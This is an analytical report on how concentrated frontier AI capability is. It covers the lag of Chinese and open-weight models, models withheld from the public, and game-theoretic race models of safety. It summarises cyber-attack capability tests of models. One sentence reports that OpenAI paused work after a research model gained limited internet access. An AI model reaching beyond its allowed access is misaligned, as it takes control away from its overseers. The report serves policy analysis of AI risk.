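Together, these results suggest that the best Chinese and open-weight models are more like six to nine months behind than four. (The two groups largely overlap, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.) It's less clear whether the lag is growing. CAISI saw it widening in May 2026, while Artificial Analysis's index showed it fairly steady over the same period. By November, Tom's Hardware was reporting a possible lag of nine months and citing chip export controls as one of the causes. In cybersecurity, UK AISI found that the lag had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months seen through most of 2025.

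A lag in months is an average, so it can hide large gaps on particular tasks. In July 2026 UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that on average Kimi K3 got to step 17, while the best American models got to between 28 and 29. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, the American models took full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

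Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated network in one of its ten attempts, while the best American model did so in seven of ten. The network had no defenders, so the result overstates the danger to a well-run company, but an attacker who can try ten times may not care much about the average success rate. For a planner worried about misuse, when a downloadable model first succeeds may matter more than how many months it trails the best models.

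### Models that outsiders can't test

These scores and lags cover only models that outsiders could test. Epoch AI warns that its estimated lag may be too short because the leading closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was one such model. In November OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. According to PYMNTS, the model had found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser during testing.

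Even a released model can be less capable for customers than for its developer. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities, whereas the public gets them with the safeguards on.

These cases show a gap between released and unreleased models, but not its size. Suppose a developer finishes a model three months before releasing it. At 14 points a year, that model would be about 3.5 points ahead of the developer's best public one, nearly as much as the spread between the top four American developers in May. Someone relying on an open-weight model six months behind the public frontier would be nine months behind the best system in existence. The true lag between American and Chinese developers is harder to estimate, because Chinese companies may also be holding back models.

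There is some evidence from April 2026 about the gap between developers' restricted models and what the public can buy, though only for cybersecurity. UK AISI said that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had shown some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since its testing began. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, but OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale the same month, so Mythos Preview was probably not far beyond what the public could buy. This is thin evidence for the size of the gap in general. Both developers had chosen to let outsiders test these models, and a developer doesn't have to tell anyone how good its unreleased models are unless some rule on internal deployment requires it.

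The table sets each measure beside the question it can help with.

| Measure | Latest result | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| HHI of model usage | About 1,150 in July 2026, on one marketplace (Akimitsu) | Do customers depend on a few suppliers? |
| HHI of model releases, by developer | About 490 in 2025 (Akimitsu) | How many organisations can build models near the frontier? |
| HHI of model releases, by country | 5,539 in 2026, provisional (Akimitsu) | How many governments have authority over those organisations? |
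| HHI of chip supply | 4,174 for memory, 8,100 for packaging, 10,000 for lithography (Akimitsu) | Who could cut off the supply of computing power? |
| Cloud market share | 63% for three companies (Akimitsu) | Roughly, who rents out computing power? |
| Capability scores | In May 2026, four American developers within 5 points of the top and three Chinese ones 8 to 10 points below it (Epoch AI) | Who has the best models that outsiders can test? |
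| Lag of open-weight models | Four months, or six on a stricter test (Epoch AI) | How soon can anyone download what only a few companies sell today? |
| Lag of the best Chinese model | About eight months in spring 2026 (CAISI); possibly nine in November (Tom's Hardware) | How long does an American lead last? |
| Lag in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months (Epoch AI); 4 to 7 months (UK AISI) | How long do defenders have to prepare? |
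| Gap between released and unreleased models | Known examples, but no reliable size | Who has the most capable system today? |

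## What concentrates capability and what spreads it

The best Chinese and open-weight models trail the leaders by roughly six to nine months. That lag reflects the balance between forces that help the leading developers pull ahead and forces that help everyone else copy them. Whether AI capability is more concentrated in 2030 than in 2026 depends on which of these forces grow.

### What a frontier model costs

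Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several can. A developer pays for training once, however many customers it gets. Suppose training costs $2 billion and serving a customer costs $50 a year. A developer with 10 million customers needs $250 per customer to cover its first-year costs, while one with 100 million needs only $70. If the larger firm charges $100, the smaller one can't match that price and still cover its costs that year. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), the same economists added that one model can serve many different markets, so the savings from size extend across all of them.

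AI is a less extreme case than ordinary software. Answering a question takes substantial computing power, especially if the model reasons at length. Models also go out of date within months, so developers must repeatedly pay the fixed cost of building them, and each generation gives rivals a new chance to compete.

*From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Second Thoughts, 2026) puts the fixed cost of developing a cutting-edge model at several billion dollars. It reports that only five companies have been able to spend that much, and that three of them have little to show for it. That assessment is harsh on Meta, which was within 5 points of the top of Epoch AI's index in May, but money clearly doesn't guarantee a place at the frontier.

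The final training run may account for surprisingly little of the total cost. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Many used far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, IT之家's Chinese news report on his post. If one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At a plausible rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $140 million.

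Hundreds of AI start-ups have raised $100 million or more, so quite a few companies could pay for such a run if they knew exactly what to run. Much of the rest of the money probably goes to the experiments, failed attempts and expensive staff needed to find that out.

### Chips and data

The world's supply of AI computing power has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, by Second Thoughts' count, but developers still want more than they can get. American export controls concentrate computing power in one country by making the shortage worse for China, though some chips arrive through smuggling.

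Their effect on capability is weaker. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability requires multiplying the computing power, so a large advantage in chips produces a much smaller advantage in results. In an extreme example, xAI used 86 times as much computation as Moonshot and scored slightly lower.

Usage data could have a stronger effect, at least in theory. A popular model generates conversations and corrections that its developer can train on, which improves the model and attracts more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) models this loop with a ratio, η/μ. Roughly, η is how much the model gains from data that its use generates, and μ is how quickly the data lose their value. Several firms can coexist below a critical value of the ratio, but above it a small lead grows until one firm has the market.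 The paper argues that early models learned mostly from public text, which kept η low, and that training on human feedback and model-generated data has since moved the industry above the critical value. One remedy it proposes is to make firms share data.

This is a mathematical model, and the loop may be weaker in practice. Business customers often forbid developers to train on their data. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier while publishing their weights, even though a developer learns nothing from customers who run a downloaded model on their own machines.

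### Keeping the strongest models for approved users

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, they are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. For most work, then, the public already has the best model Anthropic offers, and the restriction on Mythos concentrates only dangerous skills in cybersecurity and biology.

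The restriction on Mythos Preview in the spring went further, because the public had no equivalent. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that holding Mythos back from February to June probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Rivals had those months to catch up before most customers could buy the model.

But a developer that withholds a model can still use it, and competitors can't learn from a model they can't query. ChinaTalk gives an example in which Chinese developers gain six months of progress by following American ones closely. If the Americans hold every model for an extra six months, the Chinese lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. Their lag behind the best public model might shrink while their lag behind the best model in existence stayed the same or grew.

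Restricted release can also be profitable. Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* argues that in cybersecurity the second-best model is a poor substitute, because a bank needs defences at least as good as the attackers' tools. The same could be true of financial trading and lawsuits. If so, customers in these fields will pay a great deal for a slightly better model, and the leading developers can spend that money on the next one. The argument is much weaker for routine office work, where a cheap, six-month-old model may be adequate.

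### How followers catch up

ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to cyclists who ride in the leader's slipstream. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. The second figure is a judgement, since no one can observe that scenario. If it is right, following American work roughly halves the lag.

Capability spreads partly through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a rival model's answers to a large number of questions. Followers can also buy the specialised datasets and practice tasks that the leaders used, for less than the leaders paid. Some information gets out through espionage, blog posts and conversations at San Francisco parties.

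Knowing what works saves a lot of effort. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 documented steps. Two of the most active contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. A newcomer can read the 82 steps without having to repeat that failed work.

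Published research also spreads capability, and on a larger scale. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design underlying today's leading language models, and Google's competitors built on it. People also take knowledge with them when they leave a company. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and within a few years their company was competing with OpenAI for the lead.

Open-weight releases spread capability the most, because they give away the trained model itself. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor are among the American companies using Chinese models, according to a congressional report that The Record covered in November. This use may also take revenue from the leading American developers. It depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish their weights and on the US government continuing to allow American companies to use them. The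 report recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and warns that companies would need years to remove them.

### Who gains from better algorithms

In his December post, Kaplan wrote that model capabilities have grown in recent years mainly because of better algorithms rather than larger computers.

His data illustrate the point. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had losses of 0.904 and 0.902 but scored 127 and 149. Most of the improvement must have come after pretraining, largely from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Reinforcement learning also uses computing power, so ideas alone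 may not explain the higher scores.

Better algorithms make it cheaper to reach a given level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $140 million today would cost about $57 million in six months and $23 million in a year. But a follower saves this money only if it knows the new methods, so if the leader keeps them secret, the leader's costs fall while the follower's stay the same.

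Developers are trying to keep these methods secret. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before the report came out. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, said that publishing the causes of its speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also called the information commercially sensitive. Both reasons suggest that rivals could use the methods fairly quickly if they had them, so Anthropic's lead depends partly on how well it keeps secrets.

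Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is consistent with his claim about algorithms because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a developer that lost half its chips could make up the loss with less than five months of algorithmic progress. This assumes it would keep making discoveries at the same rate with half as many experiments, which seems unlikely unless it was copying other developers' discoveries. A country short of chips may therefore be able to stay close to the frontier for years without ever taking the lead.

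### The arithmetic of a lead

A lag in months doesn't show how much better the leading model is. For that, a planner also needs the pace of progress:

capability gap = lag × pace

If the frontier rises by 14 index points a year, as Epoch AI found, a developer three months behind trails by 3.5 points (14 × 0.25). At three times that pace, the same developer would trail by 10.5 points.

| Lag | 14 points a year | 28 points a year | 42 points a year |
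|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 6 months | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| 9 months | 10.5 | 21 | 31.5 |

If a 5-point gain still roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete, a model with a 3.5-point lead can complete tasks about 1.6 times as long as its rivals can, and a model with a 10.5-point lead can complete tasks more than four times as long. A three-month lead that was a minor commercial disadvantage for rivals in 2025 could be a serious military or economic advantage in a year of very fast progress.

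In the table, all developers speed up together. Suppose instead that a follower starts six months behind, with both developers advancing at 14 points a year, and then only the leader doubles its pace. After a year, the capability gap has tripled from 7 points to 21, but the lag has grown only from six months to nine. Measuring only the lag would greatly understate how much the capability gap has grown.

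### Does AI speed up its own developers?

A developer whose AI does much of its research could improve that AI faster, and so speed up its research again. If this works, it could turn a short lead into a lasting one. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

METR's review found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It gave little weight to informal polls in which some employees thought the latest model made them up to 12 times faster.

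The data also fit a milder interpretation. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph and suggested one large jump with Mythos, followed by growth at about 1.6 times the earlier pace. Progress has also accelerated before without much help from automated research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024 and links it to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which rivals soon adopted.

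Google DeepMind gave a different account of its own work in October. It had seen no significant speed-up even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless a lot changed in between.

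Among published curves of pretraining loss, OpenAI's shows the sharpest acceleration. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that loss across 13 OpenAI models fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to the automation of research, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

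Another LessWrong user, gw (2026), proposes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and gained two years of ordinary human progress at once. This fits thezvi's observation, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A developer that has cleared its backlog can't make the same gain again, so the curve is weak evidence that OpenAI's research will keep accelerating.

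Some sceptics doubt that AI can do much real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply, and that the gap is growing. In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, the two best agents, running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved the training time by only about 1 and 1.5 per cent. But METR started from a highly optimised record, and both models are older than those Anthropic was using by October.

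Others accept that AI is useful but expect computing power to limit the gain. Suppose that a share s of research time goes on waiting for experiments that AI can't shorten, and that AI makes everything else k times faster. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

If half the time goes on waiting, AI that does the rest of the work ten times faster gives an overall speed-up of 1.8, and even infinitely fast AI gives at most 2. A company with slightly worse AI would then face nearly the same limit as the leader, which would keep rivals with plenty of chips close together. This would help Chinese developers less, because they can run fewer experiments to begin with.

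METR found no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic, perhaps by a lot, but this may not give it a lasting lead. Rivals have their own capable models and can buy access to Anthropic's public ones, so only the speed-up from unreleased models, secret methods or extra computing power is exclusive to Anthropic. A planner could look for evidence of a lasting lead in the lag between the top few American developers. If one of them had found a self-reinforcing advantage, the lead should stop changing hands every few months.

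### What a crash would do

All these forces depend on investors continuing to pay for chips and research, so a market crash could change who stays at the frontier. *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Wheeler, 2026) warns that a bust like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, railways with about a quarter of America's track went bankrupt, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined many of them into a few large systems. In AI, the most likely buyers would be companies with large profits from other businesses, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. A developer that relied on outside money might have to sell itself even if it had the best model.

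The Open Frontier scenario from the Government Office for Science has the opposite outcome. Businesses move to open-weight models, which are cheaper and need less computing power. The leading developers' valuations fall, and this sets off a wider correction in 2028. By 2030, customers can choose among competitive American, European and Chinese suppliers. In this scenario, though, competition is at least as much a cause of the correction as a result of it. The Slow Burn scenario also has a correction in 2028. Many start-ups collapse while the large technology companies prove resilient, much as Wheeler fears, but the gap between open and closed models still narrows.

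Whether a crash concentrates capability probably depends on what causes it. If the cause is that models have become interchangeable, a company that buys a failed rival gets little that it couldn't have downloaded. Interchangeable models would also be bad for investors, since Gahntz finds that only one of his four futures, Big AI, justifies the leading developers' valuations. If lenders lose patience while the best models are still well ahead, the buyer gets chips, experienced staff and unpublished methods, and capability becomes more concentrated.

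A crash would also slow the frontier by cutting spending on research, and at a slower pace the same lag leaves a developer less far behind in capability. At 7 points a year, a developer six months behind would trail by 3.5 points. In Slow Burn, competition shifts to price, which favors China because of its energy supply and manufacturing capacity. Blocking mergers would keep more American developers independent after a crash, but it wouldn't give any of them the money to train another frontier model.

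## Whether fewer developers take more care

A crash or mergers could leave fewer companies at the frontier, and many people would expect the survivors to be more careful. A developer that spends an extra three months testing a model may lose customers to a rival that skips the tests, so with fewer rivals it should have less reason to hurry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this pressure on companies and adds that countries may face it too, especially if they think others aren't taking comparable precautions.

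This pressure may depend on how many rivals there are, how close they are to one another, and how badly each wants to beat the others. Several researchers have built mathematical models of the race to separate these effects.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model works as follows:

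- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ.
- Each team picks a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score finishes first.
- The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works.

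Enmity, e, is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ = 2, the strongest possible team leads the weakest by twice what any team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew their budgets but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

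The team's chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team on average, and losing to a rival is worth s(1 − e), so winning is worth se more than losing. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/µ.

Taking less care raises by ε the chance that a team's AI will cause a disaster. This matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, so the expected increase in risk is ε/n.

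In equilibrium no team can do better by changing its safety level alone, so the gain must equal the cost:

se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

Teams take less care when they have more rivals. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but the team suffers from its own carelessness only when it wins. A team that wins one race in five therefore takes less care than one that wins half the time.

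The teams would all be better off if they could agree to be careful. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5 and has an expected payoff of 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would have an expected payoff of 0.5, but either could then gain by secretly choosing a lower safety level.

### Two teams, five teams, and what they know

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

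| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In every row, five teams are more dangerous than two, and both groups are safest when they know nothing. The reason differs between the other two rows.

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. The most capable team still wins, so the danger comes from races in which even the winner is weak. When capability matters a lot, adding teams can reduce this danger, because at least one of them will probably be strong. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the probability of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five.

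When teams know everyone's capability, the leader's choice of safety level depends on its advantage over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up has to go down to s − Δ to catch up. Winning at that level is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, and losing is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up stops trying once s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), so the leader can set its safety level as high as Δ/e without being overtaken. A leader with a small advantage therefore has to take large risks. Adding more teams makes these risks larger because the top two tend to be closer in capability. The average gap between them falls from µ/3 with two teams to µ/6 with five.

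In this version of the model, two developers with nearly equal capability are more dangerous than ten with one far ahead. A planner should therefore measure how far ahead the leader is, as well as count the developers. In May 2026 the top four American developers were within 5 points of each other on Epoch AI's index, which would leave the leader little room for caution.

The results assume a single race with one finish, in which coming first is very valuable and only the winner's safety matters. They also assume that precautions always slow a team down, although in practice an AI model that reliably follows instructions may also sell better. The basic case assumes that safety depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams, so halving the enmity between four teams has the same effect as removing two of them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the race model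 to firms that promise in advance to share the winner's gains, which would leave the losers better off.

### What later models change

A later model, from Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), replaces the single score with a budget that each firm divides between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, the industry spends more of it on speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it might as well try to win.

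In the same model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms they can also reduce the risk, because firms spend some of them on safety. Limiting chips in a concentrated industry could therefore increase the risk.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares having fewer labs with having a common speed limit. He models a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the total hazard by at least

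Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize as a share of everything the labs stand to gain. The first term grows with N because each lab bears only part of the danger it creates. The second term reflects the prize a lab could take from its rivals. In Gan's example, the threshold is 5.0% for two labs, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. Labs bound by a common rule would accept a delay for a reduction of 0.25%.

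| Arrangement | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing labs | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing labs | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that three labs would race at that speed, so the levels in this table shouldn't be read as forecasts. The table is more useful for comparison. Going from three labs to two helps, but a rule that binds all three helps far more. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets 27% of the benefit of a common rule.

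Gan also finds that if every lab published its capability research immediately, they would all slow to the coordinated pace, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, labs delay releases and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read whatever the labs publish. Still, spreading capability removes the race in this case, which is the opposite of what the simple argument for fewer developers implies.

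In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of that research. The firms can race or pace themselves so that capability never outruns safety.

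Suppose that a year of racing raises a firm's profits by 10%, that a rival's year of racing lowers them by 6%, and that safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. If both race, their profits grow by about 4% a year, and if both pace, by about 2%. With a constant hazard, the formulas then give three ranges:

- If racing carries a disaster risk below 2% a year, the firms can't sustain pacing, because the extra growth is worth the risk.
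- Between 2% and 5%, they can sustain pacing only if each finds out quickly enough when the other speeds up.
- At 5% or more, they can sustain pacing even if each can hide its progress for a long time.

Two firms can therefore race as the simple argument predicts, and a moderate danger may not stop them. Secrecy makes cooperation harder because a firm that hides its progress for six months can build a lead equal to three months of racing before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing an outside evaluator, such as METR, inside each company could shorten that delay.

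This seems to contradict the 2013 finding that information raises the danger, but that finding concerns a single sprint, where a leader who knows that a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. In a long contest, seeing a rival's progress lets each firm keep an agreement and abandon it if the other cheats. Developers in 2026 release AI models every few months and can respond to one another, so the long contest is probably the better guide, at least until one of them believes that the final sprint has begun.

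Competition can also delay deployment. In Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), *AI Safety and Competition*, a firm may deploy too early to gain an advantage by being first, but it may also wait for rivals to try a risky technology and learn from what happens to them.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In its game, unsafe moves brought faster progress but accumulated risk. Players' unsafe choices depended on their position in the race rather than on the level of risk or their general attitude to it. Each player bore the risk of their own unsafe moves, as in the earlier race model of *To regulate or not* (2019), so the game didn't test whether people are more careless when everyone shares the danger. But it does suggest that the developer to worry about could be the one that has just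 fallen behind, which can happen even with only two developers.

### The case for one project, and the case against

If having fewer competitors makes AI development safer, having a single project might be safest. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if the United States and its allies combined their AGI efforts. Forethought expects less racing between Western developers, although teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation could also achieve some of the same benefit without a merger.

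A merger would also remove some useful competition. Rival companies examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and make safer products when customers can tell the difference. Fewer outside experts would have both the skill and the motive to expose a single project's mistakes. The project's leaders would have more opportunity to seize power, which is the main reason Forethought tentatively thinks centralisation would do more harm than good.

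Combining Western computing power could either reduce or intensify racing with China. It might increase the American lead, and a longer lead allows a longer pause before China catches up. CAISI estimated the lead at eight months in the spring, which would limit a pause to eight months at most. But China might respond by combining its own developers, and a project that politicians had justified as the way to beat China could be hard to stop at the crucial moment. Some critics doubt that the merger would increase the lead at all, because one large bureaucracy would probably be run less well than the best of several competing companies.

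Concentrating development could also make theft either more or less likely. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get the government's best security, but it would be a more attractive target. Suppose three separate projects each have a 10% chance per year of losing their model's weights, independently of one another. The chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A single project would be safer than the three unless extra attention from foreign spies pushed its own annual risk above that level.

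Supporters of a merger argue that defenders would have one set of software to check instead of three. Sceptics answer that the government could give several companies the same protection, and that a crash programme might employ more people in total, any of whom could leak. Neither side has good numbers. Design errors would also be harder to catch in a single project, since it would have no independently built system to compare with its own.

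One compromise is to let many companies adapt the joint project's models and compete to sell them. A stricter version would let the project do only the expensive pretraining and ban it from selling anything. This would preserve some competition without a race to train the largest model. Forethought warns that such limits would last only as long as the government wanted them, whereas rival companies have to compete.

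### Pauses, policies and the dispute over slowing down

Some developers' safety policies explicitly account for pressure from rivals. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar provision.

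These clauses are good evidence that developers expect their rivals' behaviour to affect their own precautions, but weaker evidence about the effect of the number of developers. One careless rival is enough to trigger such a clause, so cutting the field from six developers to three would help only if it removed the careless one.

OpenAI also paused some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. So a developer in a close race can pause some of its work, at least after something has gone wrong.

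But these pauses gave up little progress. At the 14 index points a year that Epoch AI measured, eleven days is worth about 0.4 points. The pauses don't show whether OpenAI would stop for six months while its rivals continued, or whether it would have stopped sooner with fewer rivals. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos from February to June is a better test because the company gave up much of a lead of several months. The decision is consistent with the idea that a developer with a large lead is freer to take more care, but one case can't establish that.

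In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to "pace the frontier". The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Microsoft also supported some kind of slowdown, according to NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), though they disagreed about how to do it. Smaller companies objected. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimated that the institute's model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, a gap that an industry-wide freeze would preserve. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down.

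A slowdown could make AI safer and still entrench the largest firms. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a company may want common rules because they reduce the pressure to cut corners, so its support for regulation doesn't prove public spirit or self-interest. The rule's design matters more than the company's motive. A rule that pauses every developer would keep Bellamy's institute six months behind. A rule that pauses only developers at the frontier could in principle let the institute catch up in about six months, or somewhat longer if it depends on learning from the leaders' new models. The second rule would protect competition but put more developers at the frontier, which increases the risk in the race models.

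On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* describes its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

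Without a speed limit, if all three labs in Gan's model used 25% of their computing power for safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the labs didn't respond to the extra safety by racing faster. With the same share of computing power for safety and a common speed limit, it would be about 4%. The model can't measure how well the accord's audits work, and good audits might prevent accidents that the model doesn't describe.

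The accord fits poorly with the claim that fewer developers take more care. The industry was concentrated enough for its leaders to sit around one table, and several of them had just said they wanted to slow down, yet the agreement they signed set no limit on speed. Trump opposed a slowdown, and competition law discourages rivals from arranging one privately, so even a small number of companies may be able to coordinate only if their government wants them to.

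### Why two states can race as hard as many firms

Akimitsu describes frontier models as competitive among firms but contested between two states. In the basic 2013 model, a contest between two states could be enough for a dangerous race. Five companies that compete commercially but would not be devastated if a rival won might have e = 0.4. Then en = 2, and with µ = 1 the probability of disaster is 50%. If they merged into two national projects, each of which thought the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster, e would rise to 1, en would still be 2, and the probability of disaster would still be 50%.

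Governments may well feel strong pressure not to fall behind in AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first country with superintelligent AI could use it to improve its AI further, develop new weapons and easily neutralise its opponents' defences. A government that believes this sees second place as defeat. Trump said "Whoever wins super intelligence wins" when he signed the accord, according to IANS. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

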